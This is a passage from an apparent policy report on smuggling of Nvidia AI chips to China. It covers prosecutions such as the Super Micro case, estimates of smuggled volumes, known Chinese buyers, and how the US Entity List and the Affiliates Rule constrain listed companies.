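One participant has therefore admitted that he joined a conspiracy to smuggle servers to China. But a guilty plea admits the offense, not every allegation in the indictment, and it binds only the person who makes it. The $2.5 billion total, the friendly auditor and the roles of Liaw and Chang are still allegations. Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reported that Liaw pleaded not guilty on April 1, 2026. He is next due in court in May 2027. Chang, who prosecutors say lives in Taiwan, has not appeared in court.

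On the day of the charges, Super Micro said that it is not a defendant (*Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office*, 2026). Its chief executive, Charles Liang, later wrote that the three men had deceived the company too. The company cut ties with them, and its independent directors opened an investigation. In August it said that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. This careful wording leaves out Liaw, who had been a senior leader until March.

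Prosecutors announced on December 8 that they had added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen they describe as a fugitive, to the case (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). Shao's companies allegedly served as a front to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and for customers in China (AFP in The Korea Times, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, 2026). The Justice Department says one of these companies develops components for Chinese missiles and radar. The US attorney said that some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military.

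The March indictment placed brokers and Company-1 between Super Micro and China. In the new charges, prosecutors also allege that a Chinese businessman used his own firms to place orders for another intermediary, which had its own customers.

### Other cases and other routes

Operation Gatekeeper, a Texas investigation, involved much less money but has produced firmer admissions. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using shipping papers that misdescribed the goods and the recipients. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the scheme. Authorities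 seized over $50 million in chips and cash.

In December 2025, the department announced charges against two more men, which were unproven at the time. Fanyue "Tom" Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, allegedly obtained chips through straw buyers, who buy goods for someone they do not name. The buyers said the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no license. Workers at several American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand, "SANDKYAN", and the export papers described the contents as generic computer parts.

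The other man, Benlin Yuan, ran the Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company. He allegedly recruited people to inspect the relabeled chips for a Hong Kong logistics company and agreed that the inspectors should not mention China. According to the charging documents, both men also conspired with employees of "a China-based AI technology company". This is the closest any of these cases comes to an AI developer, but the department did not name the company, which could be either a server dealer or a laboratory that trains models.

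The false customer in the Super Micro case was abroad, but some of those in Gatekeeper were in the United States, where the controls are weaker because a domestic sale is not an export and normally needs no license. The 2023 headquarters requirement does not change this. A Chinese-owned company in Virginia may buy Blackwell chips and run them there, and the law is broken only if someone sends them abroad without a license. CBS News has reported on Chinese-owned buyers inside the United States. The seller in such a deal files no export papers, so BIS may have no record of the sale.

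In a small case in Florida, prosecutors allege that Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, bought chips that were meant for China. EconoTimes reports that, according to prosecutors, the firm had never completed a real estate deal. When the Justice Department brought charges in November 2025, it alleged that 400 A100s had reached China and that investigators had stopped later shipments of H100s and H200s. A real estate agency ordering data center chips is a fairly obvious warning sign. But Avellar and Grunewald give a low effectiveness rating to checking a buyer's declared use against its line of business, perhaps because a front company can choose a more suitable name.

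Earthmade Computer was a server business in California, so its purchases would have looked normal. US authorities arrested its owner on October 1, 2026. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the indictment, which alleges that more than $300 million worth of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false end-user paperwork. Some held A100s and H100s, and others held Nvidia's RTX 4090 and 5090 gaming cards. The gaming cards can run AI models but lack the fast direct links between chips that large training jobs rely on, so the dollar figure is a poor guide to how much training capacity China gained.

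According to the same paper, the two defendants in the Los Angeles case allegedly shipped chips from October 2022, the month the controls began, to July 2025.

In early 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud in a case over servers worth about $390 million, which went from Singapore to Malaysia. They are accused of lying to the suppliers about who would use the servers. Singapore does not enforce American export rules as such, and a court could convict the men without finding that any of the servers reached China. The charges alone are therefore not enough to count the $390 million as smuggled.

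In an indictment dated August 24, 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors in Keelung named nine people and alleged that 74 of the 130 B300 servers in a deal entered China, according to EconoTimes. The B300 is a later Blackwell chip. At the usual eight chips per server, 74 servers would hold 592 chips, or roughly 1,500 H100-equivalents if a B300 counts the same as a B200. The Keelung figure is more useful than most of the American ones because it separates the servers in the deal from those that allegedly arrived.

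These cases range in size from a few hundred older chips to billions of dollars' worth of servers, and their routes range from a Florida office to a chain of companies across Southeast Asia. In all of them, intermediaries between the seller and the final user were accused of lying about the customer. The seller's paperwork was often in order. Rajaraman and colleagues note that in the Los Angeles and Earthmade cases, investigators reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records months or years later, because the chips did not report their location.

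### How much BIS can check

BIS is a small agency for this work, and it also has to police exports of machine tools, aircraft parts, chemicals and everything else on its control lists. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for it in fiscal year 2027, more than double the roughly $191 million it had in 2024. The servers that prosecutors say went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025 cost more than the $450 million requested. Avellar and Grunewald write that even the larger budget would not fully close the gap, and they also blame outdated technology.

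BIS has even fewer staff abroad. It relies partly on export control officers posted overseas to carry out end-use checks, and in 2025 it reportedly had only one for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Most of the routes above run through that region. One officer could not have counted Company-1's 2,107 supposed servers and tested that each one worked while also monitoring every other importer in the region.

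More money would increase the number of inspections more than it would improve their quality, because BIS often has no current inventory to inspect against. Avellar and Grunewald suggest having independent auditors, accredited by BIS, do some of the inspections. No such system exists yet, and the Super Micro case shows how one might fail. If the seller or buyer chooses the auditor or controls the auditor's access, the auditor may be friendly to them, so BIS would have to decide which auditor inspects which site.

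The November 2026 rule will add to BIS's workload by requiring license applications for many previously exempt sales to Malaysia, Singapore and the three other countries. Reviewing these applications should expose buyers like Company-1 before the goods ship, if staff have time to check where the servers will be installed and who is paying for them. But the people who allegedly forged leases to show Super Micro's compliance staff could have submitted the same leases with a license application.

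### Middlemen as cover and as witnesses

The middlemen give a large developer considerable protection. It can buy chips from a dealer in China, who bought them from a broker, who had a company in another country place the order. The developer never has to contact Super Micro, sign an end-use statement or send money to the United States. It would still violate the EAR if it knew that the chips had left the United States illegally, but the dealer and the broker would have the evidence. Super Micro's records would not show it, because the company would not know that the developer was involved.

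Large schemes need many people, any of whom could talk to investigators. EconoTimes counts 14 defendants in five American cases, and the Keelung case adds nine. The Super Micro indictment describes executives at Company-1, several brokers and a logistics company, and somebody must have built the replicas. Sun has already promised to testify if prosecutors want him to. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the defendants used encrypted apps to discuss how many servers to order and where in China to send them. Prosecutors can describe these messages, so they presumably have some of them and may know the addresses of data centers that received the servers.

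An address does not always identify the user, because a data center may rent out its machines. The people closest to the final user tend to be the hardest to question. Shao is a fugitive, Chang is in Taiwan, and a dealer in Shenzhen has little reason to help an American court. The March announcement in the Super Micro case named no customer in China, but prosecutors were charging the sellers and did not need to name the buyers.

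The risk of exposure grows with the size of the order. A company that wants 200 chips can buy 25 servers from a dealer's stock, and hardly anyone will know. A developer that wants 10,000 matching chips for one training cluster needs 1,250 servers, delivered close together and installed at a site with enough power. That requires an operation on the scale of Company-1, with its warehouses, false leases and dozens of people who know something about the scheme. The developer could split the order among many dealers, but it would then have to trust more middlemen.

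Being outside the United States also protects a developer less from BIS than from prosecutors. To convict a developer's managers, the Justice Department would have to prove what they knew and get them into an American courtroom. BIS can add a company to the Entity List without doing either, so one cooperating broker's testimony could be enough to harm a developer that no American court can reach.

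## How many chips arrived and who bought them

Investigators and journalists have found only some of the smuggled chips, so any total depends on a guess about how many they missed. Epoch AI's central estimate for the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the total from public allegations. Its researchers estimated the number in two ways, by scaling up the known cases of diversion outside China and by estimating how much dealers sell inside the country. The two results should roughly agree, because a smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain and then reach a user in China.

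### Scaling up the known cases

Epoch AI collected twelve cases from indictments and press investigations, leaving out attempts known to have failed. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the H100-equivalents. The alleged Super Micro scheme involves 141,000 H100-equivalents, and Megaspeed, whose imports exceeded the chips Nvidia counted at its sites, accounts for 111,000. The other ten cases range from six chips sold by a college student to an allegation involving about 10,000 H100s.

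Epoch AI discounts each case because a chip that went missing in Malaysia may not have reached China. It assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers did, because prosecutors wrote that "most" of them had. For Megaspeed, where the evidence is press reports of missing chips, it assumes that anywhere from none to all did. It then assumes that about 80 percent of what the allegations describe is accurate and that the public has learned of about a quarter of all diversion.

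The study combined these guesses in a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each uncertain input many times over and tallies the results. A rough version is possible by hand, using the midpoint of each range:

| Step | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Super Micro: 141,000, of which 75 percent arrived | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed: 111,000, of which 50 percent arrived | 56,000 |
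| Ten smaller cases at face value | 28,000 |
| Total after case discounts | 190,000 |
| Multiplied by 80 percent for accuracy | 152,000 |
| Divided by 25 percent for detection | 608,000 |

Epoch AI's median for this route is about 530,000. Getting that number by hand would require a total of around 166,000 after case discounts, so the simulation probably discounts the cases a little more heavily than these midpoints do. The method is otherwise easy to reproduce. The result depends heavily on the last line, the share of diversion that became public. If that share were only 10 percent, the estimate would be 1.5 million, and at 80 percent it would be 190,000.

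Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, so Epoch AI cites rates for other financial crimes, 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. It argues that chip diversion is easier to detect than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That argument is reasonable, but applying the 25 percent rate to chips still relies on an analogy with tax evasion.

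The study also gives inconsistent ranges for the detection rate, 10 to 80 percent in its main text and 10 to 60 percent, with a median of 24.5, in a footnote. The footnote is probably closer to what the simulation used, because its median fits a lognormal distribution, which modelers often choose for a quantity that could be wrong by some factor in either direction. The median of that distribution is the square root of the low end times the high end, which is 24.5 for 10 and 60 but about 28 for 10 and 80. The discrepancy matters only at the low end of the estimate, where a hand calculation gives 253,000 with a 60 percent rate and 190,000 with an 80 percent rate.

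The guess about how many of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China matters more. The calculation above gives about 430,000 H100-equivalents if none did and about 780,000 if all did. That difference of 350,000 is more than the total in all twelve cases, because the method assumes that three chips went undetected for every one found.

The assumption of a uniform detection rate is least convincing for the biggest schemes. A plan to move tens of thousands of chips involves more people and paperwork than a plan to move sixty, so it should be easier to detect. If, for illustration, investigators find half of the volume in schemes on the scale of Super Micro and a tenth of the volume in small ones, the estimated total falls only to about 480,000, but small schemes supply nearly half of it, compared with 15 percent under a uniform rate.

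### Counting the dealers

The other way to estimate the number of smuggled chips starts with vendors inside China. It multiplies the estimated number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an estimate of the chips that never pass through a vendor. Grunewald and Fist developed this method for their CNAS paper, and Epoch AI adapted it.

Reporters for the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors online in July 2024 and made direct contact with 25. From this, Grunewald and Fist estimated that there were between 38 and 150 vendors. Some of the 70 might have had nothing to sell or run several storefronts, while the largest dealers might not advertise. For sales per vendor, they used a range from 17 chips a month, the low end of press reports, to 1,000. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips a year per vendor, which gives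 120,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes that such dealers handle about 82 percent of smuggled chips, which raises the total to about 146,000 for 2024.

The estimates range from under 8,000 chips, with 38 vendors at the low volume, to 1.8 million, with 150 vendors at the high volume. Sales also probably vary widely between dealers, which the average does not show. Most reports describe modest sales, but *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, the *Financial Times* investigation of July 2025, describes a company in Anhui province, Gate of the Era, that sold close to $400 million worth within months of its founding. At the prices reported then, that would be around 6,500 B200s, or 16,000 H100-equivalents. A handful of such firms would sell more than all the small storefronts combined, so missing two or three of them would make an estimate of the total badly wrong.

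For 2025, Epoch AI widened its range for the number of vendors to 20–200, because fewer journalists had counted them, and allowed for much larger dealers during the months when the US government restricted the H20. Its resale-based estimate for the two years is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Online listings offer a cruder check. Grunewald and Fist searched two shopping sites and a forum in December 2024 and found 57 listings for servers with export-controlled chips and 75 for individual chips. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for the server listings and 400 for the others. Applying those averages to all the listings gives close to 100,000 chips on offer at once. Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy and probably unreliable, and some listings were surely fake. Separately, a founder of a Chinese start-up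 guessed in 2024 that China held more than 100,000 H100s.

Prices and delivery times suggest that the market was well supplied. In 2024, according to Grunewald and Fist, smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones did in the United States, and buyers waited only weeks for delivery. When racks of eight B200 chips first appeared in quantity in May 2025, they cost more than 4 million yuan each. By July the price had fallen to 3 to 3.5 million yuan (up to about $489,000), still well above the American price. "There's no shortage," one distributor told the *Financial Times*. Another claimed to have sold ten of the much larger GB200 racks for about $5.6 million each, but the newspaper could not verify this.

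### How far the estimates are independent

Epoch AI averaged the two estimates, giving more weight to the one based on diversion cases. A weighted average of 530,000 and 700,000 would therefore be below 615,000, but the published median is 660,000 because the researchers averaged the simulated draws and then took the median of the result. Both distributions have a long tail of very high values, and averaging the draws pulls the median toward that tail. The researchers explain this in the study, but it means that roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents of the headline number come from the averaging method rather than from evidence about chips.

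Averaging also narrows the interval, to between 290,000 and 1.6 million. This is fully justified only if the errors in the two estimates are independent. Five cases appear in both of Epoch AI's tables, and some of the racks on sale in the summer of 2025 may have come from the alleged Super Micro scheme. The true uncertainty is therefore probably wider than the published interval.

Two other groups have published totals, which Epoch AI converted to a common unit:

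| H100-equivalents (median and 90 percent interval) | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled in 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | uses the CNAS figure | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| Smuggled in 2025 | no estimate | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.29 million) |
| Total | no estimate | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.59 million) |

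The three estimates share much of their evidence, so their closeness is less reassuring than it looks. ChinaTalk took its 2024 number from Grunewald and Fist's CNAS report, Epoch AI took its vendor counts and sales volumes from the same report, and all three drew on a small set of newspaper investigations. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Super Micro charges became public in March 2026, and those charges are also the biggest item in Epoch AI's list. ChinaTalk's total also seems slightly too high. It counted the 140,000 chips in the CNAS median as 140,000 H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI interprets the CNAS model as including about a third weaker A100s. Correcting for this would bring ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000.

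Grunewald and Fist modeled a different kind of smuggling, in which a cloud company in Southeast Asia orders chips in bulk and sends some of them on to China. They gave it only about a 20 percent chance of having been a major route in 2024. The two cases that dominate Epoch AI's list suggest this estimate may have been too low.

ChinaTalk estimated that China also has about 460,000 H100-equivalents from lawful imports, 904,000 from Chinese designers and just over a million rented abroad, for a total of 2.8 million including the smuggled chips. A colleague separately estimated the total from how much computing power Chinese models seem to need and got nearly the same number. This is useful support for the total but weak support for the smuggling estimate, since an error of 300,000 there could easily be offset by an opposite error in the estimate of rentals. ChinaTalk's figures imply that smuggled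 chips make up about a quarter of the computing power located in China, compared with a third in Epoch AI's estimate.

### What customs records add, and the figures for 2026

Chinese import records provide evidence largely independent of court cases and reporters' interviews with dealers. Smugglers have to deceive the exporting side. But lawyers told the *Financial Times* that receiving and selling restricted chips is legal in China if the importer pays the tariffs, so smugglers have less reason to hide the chips from Chinese customs.

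Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for Epoch AI. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion gap consisted entirely of AI servers priced like those in the Super Micro case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents. This is a high estimate for the Malaysian route, because two countries' trade records often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, but it excludes chips smuggled by other routes.

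The best public figures for 2026 come from SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that China reports importing 75 times more servers by value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records where it ships goods, while China records where they were made, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. The gap alone does not prove smuggling, because ordinary office servers taking the same route would widen it too. Price is better evidence, because servers from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each after a steep rise in 2026, and only AI servers cost that much.

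Nanos and colleagues estimate that the shipments visible in public trade statistics were worth $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per server, $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers with 220,000 chips, or about 550,000 H100-equivalents if all were B200s. Licensed H200s probably don't explain the shipments through Southeast Asia, since the January license policy favors only exports that start in the United States. But the $11 billion includes some ordinary servers, and Nanos and colleagues describe only "many" of the shipments as direct imports into China. If half the value was smuggled AI servers, they would contain about 275,000 H100-equivalents, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 480,000 for all of 2025.

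The same authors write that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, but much of the supporting detail is available only to subscribers. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converted this to "up to 1.5 million" chips, which works out to one kilowatt per chip. Whole servers need more than that per chip. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load and a B200 server about 14, so 1.5 gigawatts would run roughly 1.2 million H100s or 850,000 B200s. That is a range of 1.2 to 2.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's median estimate through 2025, plus a full 550,000 for 2026, would just reach the low end of that range.

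Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. The evidence for an illegal trade of several hundred thousand H100-equivalents is about as strong as it can be without access to the buyers' data centers, but a figure as precise as 660,000 is less certain.

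### The buyers on record

Almost everything known about individual buyers comes from Chinese universities and state institutes, because they have to publish their purchases.

C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that traces illicit networks through public records, examined procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. It found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million. The chips were often one line in a much larger order, and the suppliers were typically regional resellers that were not authorized Nvidia dealers. Separately, it identified 50 shipments from 2023 to 2025 that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. They were worth $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, which is about the price of one server. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, since it counted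 only chips named in the documents.

The buyers mostly wanted the chips for mundane purposes. A companion fact sheet, C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, lists four A100s for a communications platform at a state-owned academy. Shanghai Maritime University wanted two A800s and ten gaming cards for remote control of a container terminal, but had not yet awarded the contract. The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* reports that the Hubei Earthquake Administration was among the buyers in an earlier wave of tenders, from late 2023 and early 2024.

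Some buyers do military research. *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026), a Reuters investigation of 26 records, reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University bought two H200s for its management school in October 2026 for 874,700 yuan, about $123,000. The university researches military aircraft and missiles and has been on the Entity List since 2001. Beihang University, which also has close ties to the defense industry, bought four A800s in April. Shenzhen University bought three H100s in September, and Wuhan University of Technology bought one H100 and four A100s in two purchases, one of them in June. *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that CNN later counted at least six blacklisted universities that had reported buying restricted Nvidia chips in recent years, two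 of them in the preceding few months. Harbin Institute of Technology, which works on missiles and satellites, was among four universities that bought Super Micro servers with restricted chips in 2025 and 2026, according to 3DTested's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers*, which cites Reuters.

These purchases show that the Entity List does not stop a listed organization from getting a few chips, but they don't show that the threat of listing fails to deter unlisted ones. Northwestern Polytechnical has been listed for a quarter of a century, and since 2019 BIS has refused it licenses in most circumstances, so it has little left to lose by buying two H200s from a dealer in the same province. An unlisted company would have much more to lose.

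The records also overrepresent universities, because private companies don't publish their tenders. In an earlier investigation, C4ADS and the *New York Times* went through more than 100,000 procurement documents, and C4ADS describes the buyers as listed organizations, large state-affiliated universities and research labs. Even a much longer search of this kind could have missed any purchases by a private company such as Alibaba.

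### Companies and data centers

The best evidence on which companies bought the chips is still what dealers told the *Financial Times* in 2025. They said China's leading AI companies with global operations could not order B200s in a legally compliant way, install them in their own data centers or get Nvidia's support. Independent data center operators had therefore become key buyers and sold computing services. Other customers were companies already on the Entity List and smaller companies in technology, finance and health care "that do not have strong compliance requirements". The dealers came close to saying directly that compliance keeps companies with business abroad from buying. They would know their customers, but a dealer who had sold to a famous company would have good reason not to tell a reporter.

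The newspaper also found a weak link to the large groups. The biggest shareholder of Gate of the Era was China Century, whose website named the cloud businesses of Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu as "trusted partners". ByteDance's cloud business disappeared from the site after the reporters asked, and ByteDance's business spoke of managing unauthorized use of its logo. China Century said it had never procured Nvidia chips. A logo on a supplier's website is not evidence of a sale, since small technology firms often list famous partners.

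No public record both names a company that bought thousands of smuggled chips and documents the purchase. The closest case is the unnamed appliance maker's order for 2,400 H100s, which was large enough that Nvidia required an inspection of the site. That buyer was evidently neither tiny nor an AI laboratory, and there were probably others of its size. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee recounts that The Information interviewed participants in eight smuggling networks in mid-2024, and that each gave evidence of H100 transactions worth more than $100 million. The accusation that DeepSeek used smuggled Blackwell chips would fill part of the gap in the public record, but it rests on different evidence.

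Suppliers are named more often than buyers. The Wire China found that at least 23 Chinese companies that Nvidia lists as partners had won bids since 2022 to supply organizations on the Entity List, including a unit of the Chinese military. The records do not show that every deal included Nvidia products.

### Could small buyers have taken the rest?

More than 99 percent of the estimated total of smuggled chips has no publicly known final user. The 56 chips that C4ADS counted and the 20 or so in the Reuters purchase records add up to fewer than 100, and a few of those may be old stock that entered China lawfully. Adding the appliance maker's chips brings the number to about 2,500, while Epoch AI's median estimate corresponds to 466,000 physical chips.

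Universities cannot account for many of the chips. If a thousand institutions had each bought 50, far more than any of the purchases above, they would hold about a tenth of the total. Companies ordering 200 or 300 chips at a time, as one vendor described, could account for more. It would take about 1,900 orders of 250 chips over two years, or roughly 18 a week nationwide. That is a lot of companies, but it is possible in an economy of China's size, particularly if a few dozen placed orders as large as the appliance maker's.

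Independent data centers could hold the most smuggled chips. Quartz reported that firms planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in some three dozen data centers in China's western deserts, though nobody has shown that they obtained the chips. The plans average about 3,200 chips per site, and fewer than 150 sites of that size could hold all the chips in Epoch AI's median estimate. The *Financial Times* described the projects built on smuggled chips as much smaller than the giant clusters of the leading technology companies.

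The estimated total is large, but it doesn't show whether any large developer bought smuggled chips. A developer that secretly acquired 20,000 B200s would hold about 50,000 H100-equivalents, which is less than 8 percent of the median estimate and well within its margin of error.

Distributors told the *Financial Times* that black market sales of B200s and other restricted chips dropped noticeably after Washington announced in July 2025 that it would allow H20 sales again. Some customers evidently saw the legal but much less powerful H20 as a substitute, which makes more sense for a company that runs finished models than for one that trains them. This fits a market made up largely of ordinary businesses and the data centers that serve them, although large groups were also eager to buy H20s.

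It is hard to tell from a data center's purchases who uses its chips. Northwestern Polytechnical bought two H200s, but in January 2026 its cybersecurity school also signed two seven-month contracts with Chinese suppliers, each to rent a server with eight H200s. The school wanted the servers for fine-tuning models and training them by reinforcement learning. Each contract cost about 441,000 yuan, or around 11 yuan ($1.50) per chip per hour if used continuously. The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences got a quote of 10 yuan an hour for H800s. Baptista notes that the records contain little about where the processors came from or where the servers stood, so these contracts may not all involve smuggled chips.

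At those rates, an H200 would have to be rented out continuously for more than four years to recover what Northwestern Polytechnical paid for each one it bought. Either the operators pay far less for their chips than a university buying two, or they have more capacity than their customers want. Either explanation would make renting attractive to anyone who wants to use Nvidia chips inside China but would prefer not to own them. According to the *Financial Times*, the distributors who began selling B200s in May 2025 were supplying "data centers that serve Chinese AI groups".

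## What the Entity List does to a company

A developer that rents smuggled chips from a Chinese data center instead of buying them still risks being put on the Entity List. A listed company can keep its bank accounts and continue selling to Americans, but suppliers need a license to send it almost anything American. How much this harms the company depends on what it was buying.

### Getting on the list and getting off it

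BIS publishes the list, but the End-User Review Committee decides who is on it. *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* of the EAR sets out the committee's rules. The Commerce Department chairs the committee, the State, Defense and Energy departments are members, and the Treasury joins where appropriate. Any of them may propose adding a company. The committee votes within 30 days after the chair circulates the proposal, unless all its members agree to wait.

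Adding a name to the list takes a majority vote, which means three votes when four departments take part. If the vote is tied, or a department objects to the result, the decision can go to a more senior interagency committee, then to a cabinet-level board and finally to the president. Listings are therefore partly political, and a president who wants a trade deal with China can stop one.

The standard of proof for listing a company is low. BIS's *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025) explains that the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a company is or has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. The committee does not need a conviction or a charge, and its rules do not require it to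 warn the company or hear its side first.

Handling smuggled chips would easily meet this standard. In March 2025, BIS added 80 organizations to the list, including 27 Chinese entities that it said had acquired, or tried to acquire, American items to support China's military modernization. It listed two others for selling products to companies already on the list, including Huawei.

Getting off the list is much harder, because removal takes a unanimous vote. One department can block a removal unless another takes the dispute to a higher level. A listed company may send the committee a removal request with supporting evidence. BIS (2008) added this right to the regulations in the same rule that widened the grounds for listing. The departments vote on the request under the same deadlines, and the company cannot appeal the result within BIS. The committee also reviews the whole list every year,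 according to BIS.

Removals are rare and often correct clerical errors, according to *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026), a study by economists at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. The economists kept counting removed firms as listed because, they argued, the stigma lasts. Relief can sometimes come quickly, however. Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025) reported that BIS had taken one Chinese entity off the list, and that the American distributor Arrow Electronics had won approval to resume normal business ten days after taking action. Arrow's case is probably a poor guide to how the committee would treat a Chinese AI developer, because Arrow is a large American company with a business in China.

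### What a listing takes away

Chinese companies already need a license to get the best AI chips, so a listing mainly affects their access to everything else. The committee can limit the license requirement to some items, but Albertson and colleagues write that in practice it covers all items subject to the EAR. These include American goods, software and technology wherever they are, and foreign products that contain more than a set share of controlled American content. License applications to supply the vast majority of listed Chinese firms face a presumption of denial.

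For a listed developer, the license requirement covers ordinary server processors, networking equipment, test instruments and commercial software, many of which an exporter can send to an unlisted Chinese company without a license. It also covers the weaker AI chips that BIS has begun to license. Freely available software and research are generally not subject to the EAR, so a listed developer can still use open-source machine learning tools and read American papers.

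Some entries on the list carry a footnote that applies a foreign direct product rule to the company, which can matter more than the listing itself. Suppose a Chinese company designs a chip and pays TSMC to make it in Taiwan, in a factory that uses American tools and software. If the company's entry has no such footnote, the chip may not be subject to the EAR, because it is a foreign product. The footnote can bring the chip under US control because the factory uses American technology, and TSMC then needs a license to supply it.

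Unlisted Chinese designers already had difficulty getting advanced chips made abroad. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025) sets out a rule requiring chip factories to get a license to export certain advanced chips. No license is needed if an approved designer attests that the chip is below the performance limit, or if a trusted manufacturer or packaging company verifies the number of transistors. An unlisted Chinese company can therefore still have a less advanced chip made abroad, but a footnote listing could prevent this too.

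The footnote does not stop all foreign trade with the company. Lingyi iTech (2026), an electronics manufacturer, disclosed legal advice about its sales to customers listed with footnote 1, which BIS created for Huawei. Its lawyers reasoned that the rule did not cover these sales because making the products used none of the software or technology that the rule specifies. Foreign suppliers of simple parts can keep selling to the company, but factories that make advanced chips usually cannot avoid using American tools.

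### What a listing leaves alone

A listing restricts what a company can receive but does not restrict its sales or finances. Zhipu, which BIS listed in January 2025, still reported revenue of 860,000 yuan (about $120,000) in the first half of that year from a group of countries that included the United States. The amount is small, but it shows that American customers may buy from a listed developer.

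Companies on the Entity List can also raise money. Zhipu sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and later placed new shares worth about $4 billion, with Linklaters as its counsel on both Hong Kong and US law, according to Conventus Law. The Treasury's sanctions list would have been a much greater obstacle because, unlike the Entity List, it blocks a company's assets in the United States and its dollar transactions.

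The Entity List restricts exports and transfers of items, and under the BIS opinions of 2009 and 2014, a customer who uses a computer remotely does not receive an item. Being listed therefore did not by itself stop a company from renting Nvidia chips in Malaysia through a cloud service, as long as the operator sent it no controlled software or technology.

The Entity List alone does not ban a company from renting chips, but a listing could make renting harder. Some data center operators turn away listed companies to be safe, and the H200 license condition on remote users presumably excludes them. The November 2026 license requirement for large rentals applies to all Chinese developers, listed or not, though BIS may well hold a listing against a customer when it reviews an application.

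### The 50 percent Affiliates Rule

A listing traditionally covered only the legal entities that BIS named, so a listed company's separately incorporated subsidiaries could continue to buy. For example, BIS listed the server maker Inspur Group in 2023 but did not list six of its subsidiaries until March 2025. Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes* reports that Inspur had used some of them to get around the restrictions on the parent.

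BIS tried to close this gap with the Affiliates Rule, published on September 30, 2025. The rule automatically extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties owned 50 percent or more, directly or through other companies. It counted their stakes together, so it would cover a joint venture in which one listed company owned 30 percent and another owned 25 percent. According to The Wire China, the rule extended the restrictions to more than 20,000 additional companies.

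The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025, after trade talks with China. BIS has since extended the suspension through January 10, 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). China extended the suspension of several of its own trade measures by two months at the same time (Ma, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, 2026). As of early December 2026, an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company is not automatically restricted, but it could become so within weeks if relations between the two governments deteriorate.

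Even when in force, the rule extends restrictions only from a listed company to the companies it owns, not to its investors. Alibaba and Tencent have both invested in Zhipu, and neither came under restrictions when BIS listed Zhipu. If BIS listed Alibaba's parent company instead, the rule would cover a cloud subsidiary in Singapore that Alibaba owned outright, but a minority stake in Zhipu would not bring Zhipu under the rule.

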